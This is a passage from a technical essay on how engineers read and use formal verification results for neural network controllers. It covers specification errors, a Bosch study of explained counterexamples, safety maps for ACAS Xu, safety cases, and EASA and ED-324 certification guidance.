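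The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always", without which a condition applies only to the first moment. If the engineers of the InnoCube satellite required its rotation to stay below 20 degrees per second but forgot "always", a verifier would check only the starting state. It would prove every start below that limit safe, whatever the network did afterwards. The proof would be sound, but an engineer would be wrong to take the resulting green map as a guarantee for the full fifteen minutes.

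Sentence templates can reduce such mistakes. *Modeling Compliance Specifications in Linear Temporal Logic, Event Processing Language and Property Specification Patterns* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 215 participants, who wrote more correct specifications with standard patterns than in temporal logic. Engineers can also try a property on a few trajectories, including one that should fail, before they run the verifier. A trajectory that starts slowly and then spins too fast would expose the missing "always".

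### Explained counterexamples at Bosch

The participants in these studies were mostly students, researchers and members of the public. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation at Bosch* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) involved automotive engineers, all of whom had some knowledge of formal methods. The study is about inconsistent requirements, which can arise when engineers divide a system into components. Requirements are inconsistent if the whole system can break its requirement even when every component meets its own.

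In a survey of 41 engineers, 18 found formal notations at least slightly hard to understand and 14 found them at least slightly easy. Thirty found it hard to identify inconsistent requirements, and 30 found it hard to understand why the requirements were inconsistent. Even among the 11 self-rated experts, seven had trouble understanding why. Yet 34 of the 41 thought formal methods were at least probably usable in real development work. In written comments, engineers cited incomplete models, poor scaling, lack of training and hard-to-read results as obstacles.

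Thirteen engineers then took part in a before-and-after test. They first studied an airbag system using a model checker's raw output, which was a long formula and a list of states with their variable values. After watching a video about the researchers' explanation method, they studied a power-steering system using an explained counterexample. The explanation named the conflicting requirements and their components in English-like sentences. It also marked the faulty state and showed that a control channel in "passive" mode should have been in "master" mode.

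| Result, out of 13 engineers | Raw output, airbag | Explained output, steering |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the faulty components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the inconsistent requirements | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the correct reason | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a correct fix | 4 | 9 |
| Felt that they understood the output | 6 | 12 |

These results are encouraging, especially since the engineers found the steering system harder. But the study had no control group, so the improvement may have come partly from practice. A second group that saw raw output both times would have shown how much practice contributed. The two tests also used different systems. Finally, the researchers were evaluating their own method, which could have made the engineers' opinions more favourable.

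Some of the tasks were also easier with the explanation because the engineers could copy the faulty components and inconsistent requirements from it. Finding a fix is a better test of understanding because the explanation did not contain one. The rise from four to nine correct fixes is therefore the most useful result in the study. Two participants still commented that finding a fix was difficult.

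Much of the researchers' case for their method rests on engineers' opinions. All 13 engineers agreed that the explanations helped them understand inconsistencies, but only four of the nine who gave an opinion thought they would at least probably use the method in their own projects. The main reason for reluctance was that it did not fit their existing processes and tools.

The Bosch systems also had requirements that engineers could read and rewrite. A neural network controller has no faulty line to correct, so a similar explanation might help an engineer find the bad decision without helping them fix it.

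### From formulas to maps

The hardest task in the grid-game studies was imagining every plan that a rule permitted. Engineers reading a safety map do not have to do this, because the verifier has already covered every trajectory from a proved cell. They only have to find the starting state on the map and read its label. The 45 per cent accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how well engineers would read a map.

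The mistakes in writing formulas matter just as much for maps, because every map depends on a property that somebody wrote. The tendency to answer "valid" might also affect how engineers read maps, though nobody has measured this. They might take a green cell to mean that the controller is safe in general, when it means only that the controller satisfies one property.

Engineers can also misread maps in ways that they can't misread formulas. They can mistake an unproved cell for an unsafe one, or assume that a two-dimensional slice covers all speeds. Specialists such as ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues have made the first mistake in print, so some engineers outside the field would probably make it too.

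Part of the Bosch result probably does apply. The explained counterexample showed engineers where the behaviour went wrong and what should have happened instead, and a coloured cell shows neither. The closest equivalent for a failing cell would be a trajectory that ends in failure, labelled with the last decision that could have prevented it and the action that would have worked.

People may also want to see the evidence for a green label before they trust it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' mathematical proofs. When it marked a whole proof as verified, students who had doubts did not immediately become more confident. Their confidence rose substantially as they checked that each step matched what they had meant. A safety map could similarly show the property, assumptions and computed bound for the selected cell. But the ratings measured confidence, and Siu and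 colleagues found that people can be confident when they are wrong.

No published study seems to have given engineers a safety map of a neural network controller and measured what they understood. The nearest is probably *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), in which people with no training in logic used formal queries to ask how a trained agent behaves. Most could write the queries and understand the output. Typical errors were confusing "behind" with "in front of" and ignoring the constraints on the agent's path. This suggests that a well-designed interface can make formal results accessible, but the tool answered questions about behaviour and did not display guarantees over regions of starting states.

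Research on formal specifications still often relies on ratings or postpones testing with people. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated how well specifications helped them understand a program, but such ratings can't show whether they understood it correctly. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for learning a formula from a teacher's answers to plain-language questions, but leaves a study with human users to future work. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) includes a plan to test how well engineers read specifications in two formal languages, but no results from that test yet.

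### An experiment with maps and simulation plots

A useful experiment would compare safety maps with the plots of simulated runs that engineers usually have. It would test whether a map's continuous coverage, which ESA contrasts with the discrete samples of a simulation, helps engineers make better decisions.

The researchers would need controllers whose faults they know. Three would be enough to cover very different situations:

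| Controller | Likely simulation plot | Likely safety map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained almost without emergency braking | Many failures | Large region shown unsafe |
| Fails only in a very small region, where an angle jumps from −180 to +180 degrees | Few failures or none | Small region shown unsafe or unproved |
| No known fault, but hard to verify | No failures | Large unproved region |

Engineers with the map should do better on the second controller, because if one starting state in 5,000 fails, 3,000 random runs have a 55 per cent chance of missing every failure. Engineers with the plot should do better on the third, because those with only the map might try to repair a fault that doesn't exist. Leaving out either controller would bias the test.

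Each engineer would study all three controllers, one with a plot, one with a map and one with both. The researchers would randomise the order and which display went with which controller, and would allow the same computing time for the plot as for the map. This design separates the effect of the display from the effect of practice, which the Bosch test could not do. It also needs fewer people than a design with a separate group for each display. If scores varied as much as in the first grid-game study, that design would need about 63 engineers per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Kaleeswaran and colleagues thought it unrealistic to find even 30 to 40 suitable engineers in one company.

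The engineers would first predict whether each cell that the researchers had left blank on the map and the plot was "safe" or "contains a failure", and state their confidence. The researchers would determine the correct answers beforehand by dense simulation. Half of the blank cells across the three controllers should contain failures, so that an engineer who always answered "safe" would score 50 per cent. Separate questions about visible cells would test whether engineers know what each label means, including "unproved".

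Next, the engineers would choose the most likely cause from a list that includes missing training data, the jump in the angle, an unrealistic model and loose bounds in the verifier. The list should also include "not enough evidence", which may be the best answer for an engineer who has only a map of the third controller.

Finally, the engineers would choose a fix, such as adding training data, changing how the network receives the angle, restricting the starting states or rerunning the verifier with smaller cells. The researchers would try every fix on every controller in advance, so that they could score each choice by how many failures it removed, how many new ones it caused and how much it reduced the operating range.

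## Using the results in a safety case

An engineer who has read a map correctly may then have to convince someone else, such as a certification authority, that the controller is safe enough to operate. Engineers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The main claim might be that an unmanned aircraft keeps clear of other traffic. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones about the sensors, the controller, the aircraft's response and the backup, until a test, an analysis or a proof can support each one.

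*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a process for building such arguments for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards and penalties for its own actions. The paper adapts AMLAS, a method for networks that learn from examples with known answers, and tests the process on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. It argues that building safety limits into the training is not enough, because this gives no systematic assurance over the controller's whole life cycle.

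A safety map can support a claim about the controller, but only for one property, one region, one physical model and one version of the network.

### Two claims from one map

Take the ACAS Xu map by Clavière and colleagues, which covers 90.3 per cent of the starting states with proofs. An engineer could write this claim from it:

> In every encounter that starts in a green cell of map M, the aircraft stay more than 500 feet apart for 20 seconds. This holds for flight model F and network files N when both aircraft are at the same altitude, the intruder starts 8,000 feet away and flies straight at 600 feet per second, and the ownship flies at 700 feet per second.

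The same map could also tempt someone to write:

> The neural networks prevent 90.3 per cent of collisions.

A reviewer should note that the percentage in the second claim is a share of starting positions and headings, and real traffic doesn't arrive evenly from all of them. If every intruder came from the front left or front right, the proofs would cover only about 75 per cent of encounters. Many green encounters would also have been harmless without any advisory, so the networks did not make them safe. The 9.7 per cent left unproved are not necessarily unsafe.

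The first claim is sound if the verifier is, but it may not be much use. Few intruders fly at exactly 600 feet per second, so a reviewer should ask how often real encounters meet the conditions. Other good questions are what happens after 20 seconds, how the aircraft can tell it is in a green cell, and whether the network files on board are the ones the engineers verified.

The reviewer also has to decide how far to trust the verifier. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) gives a rule for AI-based tools that makes sense here too. A tool may need no qualification (formal approval for its task) if someone fully and independently checks its output. Otherwise, the required level of qualification depends on the risk. An engineer can easily check a counterexample by simulating it, but a proof over 198,764 cells needs either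 a second program to check it or a strong argument that the first program is correct.

### What European guidance means by robustness and explainability

In conventional avionics, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains that this doesn't work for a neural network because its neurons and weights don't correspond to requirements. Tests that exercise every part of a network are easy to write, but they can't detect unintended behaviour. EASA therefore asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training and the trained network.

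Cofer, who works at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, lists three properties that an early outline of an industry standard used to show the absence of unintended behaviour:

- **Generalisation** concerns new inputs that lie between the training examples.
- **Stability** concerns small disturbances to an input, which should not cause large changes in the output.
- **Robustness** concerns inputs near the edge of the operating domain, the range of conditions that the network is meant to handle.

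Verification researchers use "robustness" differently. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, define "local robustness" by the smallest change to an input that alters the network's prediction. In Cofer's outline, this property is called stability. An engineer who submits such a proof as evidence of robustness may not have addressed the edge of the operating domain.

EASA divides explainability according to who needs the explanation. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to EASA's latest concept paper, describes explainability as telling a human enough about how a system reached its result. Operational explainability is for users such as pilots, who need the right amount of detail at the right moment. Development explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need the technical detail. The contents page of EASA's previous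 concept paper, from March 2024, lists development explainability under AI assurance, next to learning assurance, and operational explainability under human factors.

Formal verification has a clear place in learning assurance, but its place in explainability is less certain. EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities describes transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". A safety map published with its property and assumptions supplies some of this, mainly the limitations, so it could reasonably count towards development explainability. It would not meet an objective that requires an explanation of how the network reached a result. An abductive explanation comes closer, because an accident investigator could use it to find which inputs were enough to cause a turn. Neither would help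 a pilot much during an encounter, though a warning light for "outside the proved region" might.

### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the European Union's AI Act. The rules cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or act under human oversight (Level 2). According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later. The ACAS Xu networks were trained to copy a table, which is supervised learning. Many other controllers use reinforcement learning and would fall outside the proposal.

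EASA's concept paper Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026, does address them. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with a human present only remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August. A concept paper is not law, but EASA reports that it already applies the first two issues to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for an individual project.

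*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that comments on the November proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come. An engineer preparing a safety case then therefore had draft objectives to work towards, but no final rule.

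The matching industry standard, ED-324, is also unfinished. It sets out a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI, and the US-based standards body SAE calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025, and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page gave 31 December 2025 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued in June 2026, still lists the standard as under development.

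In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, a 2026 conference talk, Kirov predicts that formal methods will play a large role in assuring the safety of machine learning on aircraft. Kirov works for Collins Aerospace, which has an interest in that outcome. Cofer's slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader" among the goals of the company's work with EASA.

### Formal verification at Collins Aerospace

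That work was a joint project called ForMuLA, whose report was published in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes its test case, a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so the network controls nothing and has no closed loop. The project used formal and statistical methods to check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. Cofer adds that the properties included monotonicity, meaning the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. For instance, more wear should never increase the estimated life.

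ForMuLA is good evidence that formal results can support assurance objectives, because the regulator took part. EASA's summary does not list explainability among the objectives the methods addressed, so the project sets no precedent for submitting a safety map as an explanation. According to the summary, the tools need further development before they can handle larger networks.

Cofer describes a Collins study that used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing neural network controller for collision avoidance. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away. But the verifier also found that the network did not turn its aircraft away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. The first result could support a narrow claim in a safety case. The second is a fault that engineers would have to fix or guard against, and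 reporting only the percentage of properties passed would hide it.

*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a later Collins method that comes closer to mapping where a network's error stays below a threshold. The method divides the network's inputs into regions and uses a verifier to try to prove that the error stays below the threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, the program samples or generates more data and divides the region further. The method is for networks that approximate a function of a few bounded inputs, and Collins has demonstrated it on an avionics function.

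An invented fuel gauge shows how extra data can help. A network estimates the fuel in a tank from its level, and the error must stay below 25 kilograms. Reference measurements give 200 kilograms at 10 centimetres, 220 at 11 and 240 at 12, and the true amount never falls as the level rises. The first row leaves out the middle measurement:

| Level | True amount | Bound on network's output | Largest possible error | Result |
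|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–12 cm | 200–240 kg | 198–243 kg | 43 kg | unproved |
| 10–11 cm | 200–220 kg | 198–221 kg | 22 kg | proved |
| 11–12 cm | 220–240 kg | 219–243 kg | 23 kg | proved |

The network is the same in every row. The first proof failed because the reference data were too sparse to determine the right answer.

A neural network controller that closely approximates a table can still choose a different action. Suppose every score from an ACAS Xu network is within 5 points of the table's. If the table's best advisory leads by more than 10 points, the network must choose it too. If the lead is only 8 points, the network could choose a different one. An engineer who wants to reuse an existing safety analysis of the table would need to check both the error and the table's lead in each region.

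The evidence needed also depends on how critical the function is. Cofer suggests that engineers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements if a failure would have only minor effects. For the most critical functions, Cofer would accept only simple networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, supported by formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. On this view, formal verification is one way to justify a small controller, and networks that process camera images can't yet meet the highest standard.

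### Operating only in the proved region

Engineers can also use a safety map to set the controller's operating limits. Grese and Pasareanu suggest using proved regions as guards while a network is running. A backup controller could take over outside those regions, as Clavière and colleagues proposed for ACAS Xu. To support this in a safety case, engineers need more evidence than the map.

The measured state must lie far enough inside the proved region that sensor error cannot put the true state outside it. In Tran and colleagues' braking map, one cell covers cars 70 to 80 metres from the obstacle, with a proof for speeds up to 21 metres per second. If the distance reading can be wrong by 2 metres and the speed reading by 0.5 metres per second, the monitor should use that cell only for readings from 72 to 78 metres and up to 20.5 metres per second. This margin accounts for sensor error only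 in the decision to hand control to the network. The network still receives imperfect readings afterwards, and the proof covers them only if the model includes them.

The guarantee from the ACAS Xu proofs lasts 20 seconds. Before it expires, the monitor must either hand control to the backup or confirm that the aircraft are in a state covered by a new guarantee, for example because they are flying apart.

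The backup must be able to keep the system safe from any state in which it takes over. In the head-on ACAS Xu encounters where any network is certain to fail, a backup with the same reaction time and turning limits would fail too. To succeed, a backup would have to act earlier, turn harder or change altitude.

Cofer describes a demonstration of a different kind of monitor, which predicts trajectories during flight. A neural network and a conventional backup each plan a way round the intruder. The monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses the plans and selects one. The test scenarios included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. This kind of monitor doesn't need a map, but it assesses only the current plan, whereas a proved cell also covers the network's later decisions.

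### What to redo after a change

A proof applies to one exact set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, so no cell counts as proved until the verifier has run again. Rechecking only the cells that the retraining was meant to repair is not enough, because proofs can fail elsewhere, as they did for nine cells in Lu and colleagues' unprotected repair. A new ACAS Xu map would take about another 12 days on the same computer.

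Other changes affect different parts of the evidence:

| Change | Engineers must redo | They can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | all network proofs, the map and its operating limits | the property, the physical model and any proof of a control envelope |
| Heavier aircraft or slower actuators | the physical model and all closed-loop proofs | proofs about single network outputs |
| New processor | the comparison between deployed and verified outputs | the map, if its margins cover the differences |
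| Larger operating region | proofs for the added cells | proofs for the existing cells |

The processor matters because of rounding. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) makes it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold on the operational platform. EASA's description of AI assurance also includes configuration control, the management of versions. A simple precaution is to store a checksum of the network file with the map, so that the monitor can keep the network disengaged if the file doesn't match the checksum.
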